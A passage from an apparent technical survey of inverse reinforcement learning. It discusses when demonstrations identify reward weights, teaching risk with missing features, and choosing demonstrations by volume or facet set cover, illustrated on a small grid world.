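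Their Proposition 3.1 turns this into a geometric test. For each step, the feature vectors of the expert's actions form one set and those of the other available actions form a second. If no hyperplane separates the two sets at any step, they conclude that only the zero reward fits.

Their example has two states, two actions and one step, and the expert takes the first action in both states. If the single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the expert's actions have feature values {1} and the other actions have {0}, so any positive weight fits. If the feature is instead 1 for the first action in one state and for the second action in the other, and 0 otherwise, both sets become {0, 1}. Only a weight of zero then fits, because a positive weight favors the second action in one state and a negative weight favors it in the other.

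The conclusion is right for this example, but the proposition is not correct as stated. Suppose the expert's action has feature value 1 and the alternative has 0 in the first state, while the values are 3 and 2 in the second. No threshold separates {1, 3} from {0, 2}, yet every positive weight makes the expert optimal. The proof wrongly assumes that a direction common to all states also requires a common threshold. The threshold can differ between states because the expert only chooses between actions in the same state.

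A second difficulty is that zero is never the only fitting reward in a linear Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps. The probabilities of all next states must add up to 1, and each is a weighted sum of the features. Adding up the weights gives a vector m with m·φ(s, a) = 1 for every state and action, so the features can always express a constant reward, which makes every policy equally good. This does not contradict the proposition, whose condition can never hold in a linear Markov decision process because all the feature vectors lie on the hyperplane m·x = 1 and the proof's definition of separation allows both sets to lie on the hyperplane itself. The two-state example avoids the difficulty only because a one-step task makes no use of transitions.

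Comparing actions within each state avoids both problems. Ng and Russell's inequalities use the difference vectors μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b), where a is the expert's action. The zero weights are the only ones that satisfy the inequalities if and only if no half-space through the origin contains all of these vectors. With k weights, ruling out every such half-space requires at least k + 1 difference vectors. With one weight, two vectors of opposite sign are enough, and the grid's common weight has such a pair. That weight's feature is constant too, but a constant reward can change which actions are optimal when the agent can end the task.

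When there are few features, the expert's action in a single state can reduce the cone to zero. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with a one-step task, any number of states, and one feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, every non-negative weight fits. If the expert takes the first action in all but one state, only zero fits. An observer who has not seen that state cannot tell which case holds, so learning the exact set takes many samples.

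They propose to grade each reward by the gap between the best achievable value and the expert's value under that reward, instead of accepting or rejecting it. If the expert deviates in one of a million equally likely states, a weight of 1 leaves a gap of one millionth. The exact cone excludes that weight, just as it would exclude one that contradicted the expert in every state. In the grid, the common weight −1 leaves a gap of 1.39 from the top right, where the walk round has a value of −4.10 and the short cut has a value of −2.71.

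### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues measured the damage that missing features can do. In their model, the true reward is w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1, but the learner observes only Aφ(s) for some matrix A. The matrix might select a few of the features or mix them. They define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w\*) = max { w\*·v : Av = 0 and |v| ≤ 1 }.

The vector v is a change in feature totals that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is the most that an undetectable change of length 1 can increase the teacher's true reward. It is 0 if the learner can express the true reward, and 1 if the learner cannot detect anything the teacher cares about.

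Suppose the learner finds a policy that matches the teacher's totals to within ε, as far as the learner can see. Theorem 1 bounds the difference between their true values by

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · D,

where D is the largest distance between two points of the feature-expectation polytope and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches or shrinks the differences that the learner can detect. Even a perfect match leaves the second term.

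In the grid, the teacher has weights (−1, −4), starts in the top-right cell and walks round. The table gives the bound converted back to the scale of those weights, assuming a perfect match.

| What the learner sees | Teaching risk | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White total only | 0.97 | 50.9 | 23.6 |
| White and grey added together | 0.51 | 27.0 | 7.3 |
| Grey total only | 0.24 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
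| Both totals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner who sees only the white total can match its value of 4.095 and still collect 5.9 grey through a mix of staying put and staying in the grey cell. The bound ranks the views correctly here, but in the first three rows it is at least twice the actual worst case.

Teaching risk also depends on the units of the features. If the grey feature is 10 in the grey cell, the teacher's weights become (−1, −0.4). The risk of seeing only white falls to 0.37 and the risk of seeing only grey rises to 0.93, so the ranking reverses even though the possible losses are the same. In these units, a teacher who could reveal one feature and chose the one that lowers the risk most would reveal white. The learner could then lose 23.6, compared with 5.9 if the teacher revealed grey.

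Haug and colleagues also connect the risk to collapse. Their Proposition 1 states that any positive risk makes the teacher's optimal policy look suboptimal to the learner. As the section on width showed, this can fail at a corner, because the proof assumes a smooth boundary. The grey-only learner is another counterexample, since its risk is 0.24 but the walk round is optimal for any negative weight on grey. The policy can look optimal under a non-zero reward exactly when the slice of the cone K that the learner's features can express contains a non-zero reward.

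Their Theorem 2 is more useful for finite problems, because its proof never uses the smooth boundary. It guarantees that for some weight vector of length 1 over the learner's features, the teacher's policy falls short of the best by at most

D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The proof splits w\* into a part that the learner can express and a part that it cannot. The teacher is optimal for the sum of the two. The invisible part can account for a difference in value of at most ρD, so the teacher is within ρD of optimal for the visible part alone. Rescaling the visible part, which has length √(1 − ρ²), gives the bound. For the grey-only learner the bound is 3.2 and the true shortfall is zero. For the white-only learner, whose cone has collapsed, a weight of −1 on white leaves a shortfall of 3.1, well under the bound of 50.9.

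An optimal demonstration isn't always the best one to give a learner with missing features. Haug and colleagues show this with a corridor of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling), in which the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as the worst policy, which goes to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two. The teacher can protect the learner from this mistake by giving up some reward and alternating between the third and fourth cells instead. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the second and third.

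Their experiments used grids of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one feature each. Learners with random views of these features tried to match an optimal teacher. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less. Many learners did well even at high risk, especially when future rewards were discounted little, because a learner then only needs to know where one good block is, even if it is far away.

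They then let the teacher reveal features one at a time from a set of 70 random candidates. Choosing the feature that lowered the risk most worked much better than choosing at random, but slightly worse than simulating the learner's training for every candidate, which took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. In a smaller grid, the first features revealed were usually those of the high-reward blocks or the obstacles. Every feature in these experiments marked a block with the value 1, so the problem of units did not arise.

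### Narrow cones and excluded rewards

Using more features makes the cone more likely to include the true reward, but it also leaves more weights consistent with the demonstrations. In the grid, combining the two bases that disagreed about the repainted cell lets the reward depend on both the row and the colour. The new cone has three dimensions and contains both explanations. The observer now correctly concludes that the evidence is not enough to predict whether the person will take the short cut once the grey cell is white.

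If the cone collapses to zero for an optimal demonstrator who is not indifferent between all policies, the basis must exclude the true reward. The basis may still be wrong when nonzero weights fit, as with the rows. Excluding the true reward can also be harmless. For example, the two-colour basis cannot express a person's rewards of −1 for white, −5 for grey and 10 for the terminal cell, but subtracting a multiple of (0.1, 0.1, 1) gives colour weights of about (−2.2, −6.2), which rank all policies as the original rewards do.

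Approximations used in large problems can exclude valid costs or admit invalid ones. Kamoutsi and colleagues call restricting the cost to weighted sums of finitely many known functions a tightening, because it removes candidates, and using only a random sample of the constraints a relaxation, because it lets extra candidates in. A method that does both can return a set that omits the true cost and includes costs that do not fit the demonstrations.

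Neu and Szepesvári's experiments give some idea of how much error results when the features cannot express the true reward. Besides mixing the features, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so the true reward was generally no longer a weighted sum of them. The average error of the max-margin method rose from 0.047 to 0.247, far more than under the invertible change. Their own method's error rose only from 0.005 to 0.016. That method fits the expert's actions directly, so it can settle on a wrong reward that still reproduces the behaviour. The experiment measured errors in behaviour on the original grids, so it does not show how well such a reward would predict behaviour elsewhere.

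Recent theory has mostly kept the assumption that the true reward belongs to a known class, and relaxed others. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows the expert's policy to lie outside the policies the learner can represent, but still assumes a known reward class. Its learner tries to do well under every reward in that class, so enlarging the class to be safe also makes the learner's task harder. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the expert to act on a slightly different reward from the true one, but both must come from the same parametrised family. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers restricting the set of rewards to make inference more robust, but requires the true reward to be in the restricted set.

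An observer who doubts the features can check which conclusions still hold with a richer set of features. In the grid, once the terminal cell has its own weight, the demonstrations no longer imply that white cells are unpleasant, but they still imply that grey is no better than white. With a separate reward for each cell, the five inequalities still imply that the grey cell's reward is no higher than that of any cell in the bottom row, though the top-right cell may be worse than grey. With a separate reward for each action, even this conclusion no longer follows, because a reward of 0 for each demonstrated move and −1 for every other move also fits the demonstrations, whatever the colour of the cells.

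## How far do more demonstrations in one environment narrow the cone?

With the features fixed, more demonstrations can shrink the set of weights that fit but never enlarge it. In one environment, the set can't shrink beyond the policy cone. In the grid, one well-placed move is enough to reach that limit, while three badly placed moves leave a wedge twice as wide as the policy cone.

### What each observed move adds

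Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. Each other action b gives one of Ng and Russell's half-spaces, w·(μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) ≥ 0, so each observed move in the grid gives three. Brown and Niekum define the demonstration cone as the intersection of the half-spaces from all observed state-action pairs. A new pair can only add half-spaces, so the cone shrinks or stays the same. These half-spaces are all among those that define the policy cone, so the demonstration cone always contains the policy cone. The two are equal once the observer has seen a move from every state, and may be equal sooner.

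| Cells where the observer has seen a move | Inequalities | Policies that still match | Angle of the cone | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 3 | 256 | 180° | 50% |
| Bottom left and right | 6 | 64 | 180° | 50% |
| Bottom left, middle and right | 9 | 16 | 45° | 12.5% |
| Top middle (grey) | 3 | 256 | 84.3° | 23.4% |
| Top right | 3 | 256 | 21.5° | 6.0% |
| All five | 15 | 1 | 21.5° | 6.0% |

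The third row is Brown and Niekum's example of a demonstration that is not maximally informative. The agent starts in the bottom-right cell and follows the bottom row to the end, which leaves w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0. Equal negative weights still fit these constraints, so grey may be no worse than white. If the agent starts in the top-right cell instead, its first move alone narrows the cone to the policy cone.

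The number of policies that a demonstration rules out is a poor guide to how much it narrows the cone of weights. The walk along the bottom row rules out 1,008 of the 1,024 deterministic policies and the single move from the top right rules out only 768, yet the single move leaves less than half the angle that the walk does. Most of the policies that the walk rules out waste time, and one constraint, w0 ≤ 0, covers all of these.

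The top-right cell is informative because the two routes from it are close in value. For a person with weights (−1, −3), walking round is worth −4.10 and cutting through grey is worth −4.51. From the bottom-middle cell, the white route is worth −2.71 and the route through grey is worth −4.51, so the person would go left even if grey were much less unpleasant.

The half-spaces in the table assume knowledge of the whole policy, because μ^(s,b) describes an agent that returns to the policy after taking b. A teacher knows the policy, but an observer who has seen only one move does not. Going down from the top right is also optimal for someone with weights (1, −3), who would stay on white cells for ever. That single move is consistent with 43.5% of directions, not 6.0%. The half-spaces can also admit too many directions, as the one-step inequalities did for the start in the bottom-left cell. The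 exact set may not be convex, because it is a union of cones, one for each possible continuation. In the grid, the difference between the exact set and the one given by the half-spaces disappears once the observer has watched the walk from the top right to its end.

Brown and Niekum do not mention this difference when they prove that three common learning methods enforce the half-spaces. Those methods require the observed action to be the best one under the candidate reward's optimal policy, which may differ from the teacher's. In the grid, a learner that looks for the most probable explanation would still avoid the weights (1, −3), because under them going down is only as good as pushing against either wall, which gives the observed move a probability of only one third.

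### Testing for redundancy

Brown and Niekum's redundancy test solves one small linear program per inequality. To test a·w ≥ 0, it removes that inequality, limits each weight to between −1 and 1, and minimizes a·w subject to the other inequalities. The inequality is redundant if the minimum is zero, while a negative minimum means the solver has found weights that only this inequality excludes.

The solver returns zero for w0 − w1 ≥ 0, the redundant inequality from the bottom-middle cell. The inequality 2.539w0 − w1 ≥ 0 must stay, because the others allow (−1, −1), where its left-hand side is −1.539. A redundant inequality's vector is always a sum of non-negative multiples of the other inequalities' vectors. Here, (1, −1) equals (2.539, −1) plus 1.539 times (−1, 0).

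The program must delete each redundant inequality before testing the next one. Two copies of the same inequality make each other redundant, so a program that tested every inequality before deleting any would delete both copies.

The remaining inequalities are the facets of the policy cone, and the states they come from determine how much an observer has to see. With two colour weights, both of the grid's facets come from the top-right cell, so one move from that cell is enough. Adding a separate weight for the terminal cell does not change this. If each cell has its own reward, the five facets come from four cells. If each action has its own reward, each of the five cells contributes three facets that no other cell can supply, so the observer has to see a move from every cell.

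### How fast generic cuts would shrink the cone

A standard formula, Cover's count, gives the rate at which the cone would shrink if every inequality cut in a new direction. Suppose that n planes pass through the origin of a d-dimensional weight space, with no accidental alignments. They divide the space into

2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. To derive the formula, add the planes one at a time. The old planes cut each new plane into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Ten planes in three dimensions make 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 regions, so the average region contains 1/92 of all directions.

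| Planes | Regions with 2 weights | With 3 weights | With 8 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 92 | 1,004 |
| 20 | 40 | 382 | 188,368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2,452 | about 204 million |

With n planes and d weights, each new plane doubles the number of regions until n reaches d. The number of regions eventually grows like n^(d−1), so doubling the number of planes then divides the average region's share of the possible weight directions by about 4 with three weights and about 128 with eight. The typical angle across a region falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/n for any number of weights.

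The region that contains the true weights is usually larger than average, because a random direction is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. A random plane separates two directions at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so both remain in the same region after n random planes with probability (1 − θ/π)ⁿ. Averaging this over all directions gives the expected share of the region around the true weights. For three weights and ten random planes, that share is 3.5%, or about 1/28, compared with 1/92 for the average region. For two weights and n planes, it is 1/(n + 1), compared with 1/(2n).

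Real demonstrations shrink the cone less than this. Fifteen generic lines would leave an average of 3.3% of directions in the plane, and more lines would reduce it further. The boundaries of the grid's fifteen inequalities lie on only four different lines, because many of the inequalities penalise the same waste of time. No half-space from an optimal demonstration cuts into the policy cone, so the share stays at 6.0% however many more demonstrations the observer sees.

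### Choosing demonstrations by volume

A teacher who knows the true weights can choose the demonstrations that narrow the cone fastest. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, do this with their random-point estimate of the cone's volume. For each possible starting state, their program calculates how much a demonstration from there would lower the estimate. It adds the demonstration that lowers it most, then repeats the search with the smaller cone. If the policy is random, the program first picks the starting state with the largest expected reduction, then samples several trajectories from it and shows the most informative one.

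Cakmak and Lopes prove that this greedy choice removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of demonstrations of the same size removes. This guarantee is fairly weak. If the best three demonstrations remove 99% of the volume, the greedy three might leave as much as 37%. They state the theorem in terms of the negative of the remaining volume, but that version would mean that the greedy choice leaves less volume than the best set does.

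On four navigation tasks with three features, a learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starts as from chosen starts to perform equally well in two tasks, and eight times as many in the other two. For the first two tasks, the program chose a single demonstration, which began where two routes had nearly equal returns. Cakmak and Lopes also explained this idea to people recruited online, which improved the demonstrations they chose.

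Brown and Niekum set out to fix two faults in the volume estimate. The first is sampling error. Fifty generic cuts with eight weights leave a region that averages one part in 204 million of the original volume. Ten million random points would probably all miss a region that small, so the program would stop. If every demonstration halved the cone, 10,000 points would run out after about 13 halvings and ten million after about 23, so a thousand times as many points would allow only about ten more halvings.

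The second fault is that the estimated volume can be wrongly zero when the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state. Suppose white, grey and terminal cells each have their own weight and the teacher shows both ways out of the top-right cell. The estimated volume drops to zero, although a two-dimensional set of weights remains and even the sign of w0 is undetermined. Two actions with identical feature totals don't cause this error, because their inequality is just 0 ≥ 0.

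### Choosing demonstrations by facets

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm avoids volumes altogether. It treats the facets of the policy cone as a list of items to cover and looks for a small set of demonstrations that covers them all:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, then the feature totals μ^(s,a), which takes one set of linear equations.
2. Write down the policy cone's inequalities and remove the redundant ones.
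3. Follow the policy from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining half-spaces each trajectory supplies.
4. Add the trajectory that supplies the most half-spaces still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

In the grid, step 2 leaves two half-spaces. Trajectories starting from the grey cell and the bottom row give only w0 ≤ 0, while the one starting from the top right gives both half-spaces, so the algorithm picks it and stops. The algorithm needs no threshold for "small enough" and still works when two actions tie.

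To cover all m facets, a greedy search may need up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the smallest possible number of demonstrations, which is about 3.6 times for 20 facets. Brown and Niekum describe the set it finds as within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible, but that factor applies to covering as many facets as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum's experiment on random 9-by-9 grids compared the volume method with set cover and with randomly chosen pairs. The averages over 20 grids were:

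| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ points | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10⁵ points | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ points | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ points | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
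| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

Set cover chose about twice as many pairs as the best run of the volume method, but took only about a second. Without the redundancy test, the teacher had to show 67 of the 81 cells and gained almost nothing.

The results for random pairs suggest that the volume method's main problem was stopping too early. Brown and Niekum drew 20 pairs at random for each grid, leaving an average of 17.7, presumably after removing repeats. With about as many pairs as set cover used, the random pairs gave a loss of 0.015, far below any run of the volume method. Choosing the pairs by set cover instead of at random cut the share of wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.7%.

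A second test used 6-by-6 grids and a deterministic teacher policy, so the teacher never showed two actions in one state. Set cover used more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the volume method levelled off and consistently used too few with ten or more features. Ties between actions cannot explain this shortfall, so sampling error alone is enough to make the volume method fail.

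### Queries chosen by the learner

Both teaching methods need the true weights. A learner that doesn't know them can still ask the expert to demonstrate from a state of the learner's choosing. Brown and Niekum used set cover as a benchmark for such queries on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with ten features. Each query returned an optimal trajectory of 20 steps.

Brown and Niekum tested three rules for choosing queries. The first selects the state where the expert's action is most uncertain, the second the trajectory expected to change the learner's beliefs most, and the third the state where the learner's current best guess risks the largest loss. The three did about equally well on early queries. Later, the first did no better than choosing states at random, while the third came close to set cover. Brown and Niekum treat set cover as an approximate lower bound on the number of queries, but because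 it is greedy and aims to cover every facet, another rule could in principle reach a low loss sooner.

The ideal query would halve the set of remaining candidates, as in a guessing game. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The learner starts with a finite list H of candidate rewards, each of which predicts one best action in every state. It usually asks about the state where the candidates' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, disagree most. After t queries, the chance that its top candidate predicts the wrong policy is at most

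|H|·(1 − λ)ᵗ.

The rate λ is at most 1/4. It falls if the expert makes mistakes or if no state divides the candidates well. With λ close to 1/4, reaching 95% confidence takes about 35 queries for 1,000 candidates and about 59 for a million.

The guarantee holds only if any two states can be linked by a chain in which only one candidate changes its prediction at each link. Melo and Lopes point out that this fails when every reward is allowed, because every policy is then a candidate and the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in any other. The learner has to ask about every state, so choosing the order of the questions gains almost nothing. Active queries help only to the extent that the features connect one state to another. In the grid, likewise, one move is enough with two colour weights, but all five cells are needed when each action has its own reward.

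For experts who sometimes choose worse actions, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the expected number of queries before the learner has a policy that is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is

4h·|A|²·(|A| − 1)³·|S| / (δ·(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²),

where β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions and h, the initial uncertainty, is at most log 3 · |S||A|(|A| − 1). The proof is short in outline. As long as no policy is good enough, some state offers at least a minimum expected amount of information, and the total to be learned is finite. The numbers are far too large to plan with. For the five cells of the grid, with β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 3.7 billion queries. In experiments on random 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, a version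 of the rule that gives more weight to states the learner will often visit met the standard ε = δ = 0.1 by the 50th query.

Bajgar and colleagues also show that a plausible rule for choosing demonstrations can fail completely. An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues requests trajectories through states where the expert's action is hard to predict. One test grid contained a "jail" that the agent could not leave, where all actions were equally good. The expert's actions there were unpredictable, so the method kept requesting demonstrations from the jail. These gave no information about the reward, because every inequality from such a state is 0 ≥ 0.

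The best query also depends on the learner's goal. Once the learner has identified the better of two actions, a more exact estimate of the difference narrows the cone without improving the policy. In the grids with two starting states, the rule that Bajgar and colleagues designed to learn the reward left a higher loss than the rule designed to find a good policy. In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli measure how uninformative the existing feedback is for a given use, then choose the kind of feedback that guarantees the largest worst-case reduction in that measure.

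### Reading more into a demonstration

A learner can also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of demonstration. Suppose a teacher can start anywhere in the grid and shows only the walk along the bottom row. A teacher with weights (−1, −3) could have given a more informative demonstration by starting in the top-right cell. A teacher with weights (−1, −2) would cut through grey from that cell, and no single demonstration would be more informative than the bottom row. Both pairs of weights lie in the demonstration cone, but a learner who trusts the teacher to choose the most informative demonstration should favour (−1, −2).

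Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into a learner that gives more weight to rewards under which the demonstrations are informative as well as optimal. They tested it on the task of placing a ball in one of four bins, using 50 random rewards and demonstrations chosen by set cover. It needed fewer demonstrations than an ordinary Bayesian learner. The extra conclusions depend on the assumption that the teacher chose the demonstrations to be informative, so they aren't justified if the agent just happened to start in the bottom row.

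People do not always learn everything that a demonstration's half-spaces imply. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) taught people how a delivery robot trades off distance against mud. If the robot takes two extra moves to avoid mud, for instance, the viewer can infer that mud is at least as bad as two moves. People were worse at predicting routes that would leave a narrower cone, and they felt less confident about them. But moving gradually from less to more informative demonstrations had no strong effect on what people learned.

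*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) allows for such difficulties by giving each half-space a soft boundary. Weights on the wrong side become less probable the further they are from the boundary, but the model does not exclude them. In Narayan's user study, the participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning predicted the robot's actions best.

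Other kinds of feedback can narrow the weights beyond the policy cone, even in the same environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares demonstrations with comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better. On a small grid with two features, one demonstration left a thin wedge, and up to 20 demonstrations narrowed it little further. The wedge from comparisons was much wider at first and came close to the one from demonstrations only after about 15 comparisons. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the weights more than demonstrations do, because a person can also rank two suboptimal trajectories.

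The walk-round grid shows how much such a ranking can add. A person with weights (−1, −3), asked to choose between cutting through the grey cell and pushing against the wall once before walking round, would cut through, because that is worth −4.51 and the delayed walk −4.69. This choice implies w1 ≥ 3.195w0, which reduces the wedge from 21.5° to 4.1°. No demonstration in the grid could provide this constraint, because the person would never do either when free to take any route.

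## Can demonstrations in other environments narrow it further?

A new environment can make a person choose between options that were never alternatives in the first grid. The reward weights stay the same, but the new layout has a different feature-expectation polytope, so the policy demonstrated there has its own normal cone. The true weights must lie in both cones. With several environments, the consistent weights are the intersection of all the policy cones. This intersection is also a convex cone containing the all-zero reward, so adding environments never rules that reward out.

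### A second grid

The variant from the first section blocks the bottom-middle cell and adds a third row, so the white route from the top right has seven cells instead of five. Suppose the person who walked round in the original grid starts in the top-right cell of this one and cuts through the grey cell. The white route is worth (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁶)w0 = 5.217w0, and the short cut is still worth 1.81w0 + 0.9w1. The choice therefore implies

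1.81w0 + 0.9w1 ≥ 5.217w0, or w1 ≥ 3.786w0.

| Demonstration from the top right | Weights that fit | Angle | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid, walk round | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | 21.5° | 6.0% |
| Second grid, cut through | 3.786w0 ≤ w1 ≤ 0.1w0 | 69.5° | 19.3% |
| Both | 3.786w0 ≤ w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | 6.7° | 1.9% |

The second demonstration alone constrains the weights only loosely, since its cone is more than three times as wide as the first one. But it bounds them from the other side. The first grid shows that a grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one, and the second shows that it is at most 3.786 times as bad. This upper bound rules out the weights (−1, −10) but not (−1, −3). If the person had walked round again, the wedge would have shrunk to 14.8° instead, so either route would have narrowed the weights.

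Watching two environments is equivalent to watching one with a random start. If a fair coin decides which grid the person enters, the feature expectations are the average of the two grids' totals, and the normal cone at that average is the intersection of the two grids' cones. The corner there is 173.3°, blunter than the original 158.5°.

A new starting cell can sometimes replace a new environment. In the second grid, the white route from the cell below the top right has six cells, and the route back up through grey has four. If a person goes down from that cell, an observer again learns that w1 ≤ 2.539w0. An observer who watched demonstrations from both starting cells in the second grid would therefore not need the original grid.

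Longer detours raise the threshold to 4.795 for nine white cells and 5.613 for eleven, but never above 9.1. Beyond that ratio a person would rather push against a wall for ever, at a cost of 10 white cells, than cross. Chance removes this limit. Suppose that moving left from the top-right cell of the original grid leads to the grey cell with probability p, and otherwise to an extra white cell that also borders the terminal cell. A person who dislikes white then takes the short cut when

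w1 ≥ (1 + 1.539/p)w0.

The observer can choose p to put the threshold at any ratio above 2.539. Setting p = 0.71 tests the middle of the range that the two grids left open, and each further test can halve what remains. Ten tests would reduce the width of the range from 1.25 to about 0.001. They would leave a single ray only if the person happened to be exactly indifferent between the two routes in one of the tests and showed both.

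### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an observer could learn by designing the environments. They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Experimental unidentifiability arises when rewards fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments, such as (−1, −3) and (−1, −10). Representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove, arises because some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment and constant rewards fit any behaviour.

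Their tasks never end and every state has its own reward, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no optimal policy in any environment. They therefore rescale every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1. In the grid the task can end, so only multiplying is sure to preserve the optimal policies. The end of the task acts like an extra state whose reward the observer already knows to be zero.

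The algorithm assumes an experimenter who can rewire the environment at will. It first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay put or move to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment compares all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

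In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst, with no way back. If the agent stays, the state's rescaled reward is at least α, and if it gambles, the reward is at most α. Each experiment halves the remaining range for every state at once. With 100 states, about 20 experiments determine every reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows with log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε.

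In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person has the same private reward θ in every task, such as a concern for pedestrians, and each task adds its own reward R, such as a bonus for parking the car, which the observer knows. The person maximises θ + R, so the inequalities become (θ + R)·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0, where μ_E is the demonstrated point. Each inequality now has a known constant term, R·(μ_E − μ), so its boundary need not pass through the origin.

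In the original grid, suppose someone offers the person with weights (−1, −3) a bonus of 0.4 for each visit to the grey cell. Crossing is then worth −4.15 and walking round −4.10, so the person still walks round, which shows that w1 + 0.4 ≤ 2.539w0. This rules out the all-zero reward, because a person who cared about neither colour would have crossed to get the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 the person crosses, so w1 + 0.5 ≥ 2.539w0. These two choices confine the weights to a strip instead of a cone, and doubling the weights (−1, −3) now takes them outside it. We can therefore use bonuses to measure how strongly a person feels, as well as the ratio between two dislikes.

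Amin, Jiang and Singh show that if the agent can choose the tasks, about log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough, however many states there are. They fix the reward of one reference state at zero, which makes the tournament unnecessary. In every other state, the demonstrator chooses between staying and moving to the reference state. By raising or lowering the known reward in each state, the agent can run a binary search on all the unknown rewards at once.

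### Checking a reward in two environments

Finding an unknown reward takes more experiments than checking a known one. Brown and colleagues claim that two specially built environments are enough to check a robot.

Brown and colleagues test the robot with Amin and Singh's gambles. Let r(s) be the tester's rescaled reward in state s. In one environment, the gamble in each state is slightly worse than staying, with α = r(s) − ε(1 − γ)/2, so the robot should stay. In the other, it is slightly better, with α = r(s) + ε(1 − γ)/2, so the robot should gamble. If the robot chooses correctly in every state of both environments, its own rescaled reward for each state lies between the two values of α. Brown and colleagues show that its policy then loses at most ε in any environment.

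In the grid, the tester can check that someone's grey-to-white ratio is about 3 by using the slippery short cut with p = 0.81 and p = 0.73, which puts the thresholds at about 2.9 and 3.1. A person whose ratio lies between them should walk round in the first case and cross in the second.

The claim rests on strong assumptions. The tester must know the right reward, be able to build any transitions, and see the robot's whole policy in both environments. The robot must plan perfectly for some reward on states. The theorem lets the discount factor γ vary between environments, but the margin ε(1 − γ)/2 shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the tester must set an upper limit on γ in advance.

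Even under these assumptions, the test can wrongly pass or wrongly reject a robot. A robot with a constant reward is indifferent between all the options and may pass by luck. The proof doesn't cover this case because it divides by the range of the robot's rewards, which is zero. A robot whose reward is wrong by 0.6ε(1 − γ) in just one intermediate state never loses more than 0.6ε, which is good enough, but it fails the test.

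### When the observer cannot choose the tasks

An assistant usually can't choose its tasks, so Amin, Jiang and Singh also study a worst case in which an adversary picks every task. The agent proposes a policy for each one. If the policy would fall more than ε short of optimal, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates a better policy. The agent may never learn the weights, since the adversary could repeat one grid forever. But in that case the agent can copy the first demonstration, so the number of mistakes is a better measure than the width of the cone.

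Their agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights and acts optimally for the weights at its centre. When it makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the agent's under the true weights but no better under the central ones. The demonstration therefore rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid, whose volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one, where d is now the number of weights. No cut removes weights within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink for ever. The number of mistakes is at most

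2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

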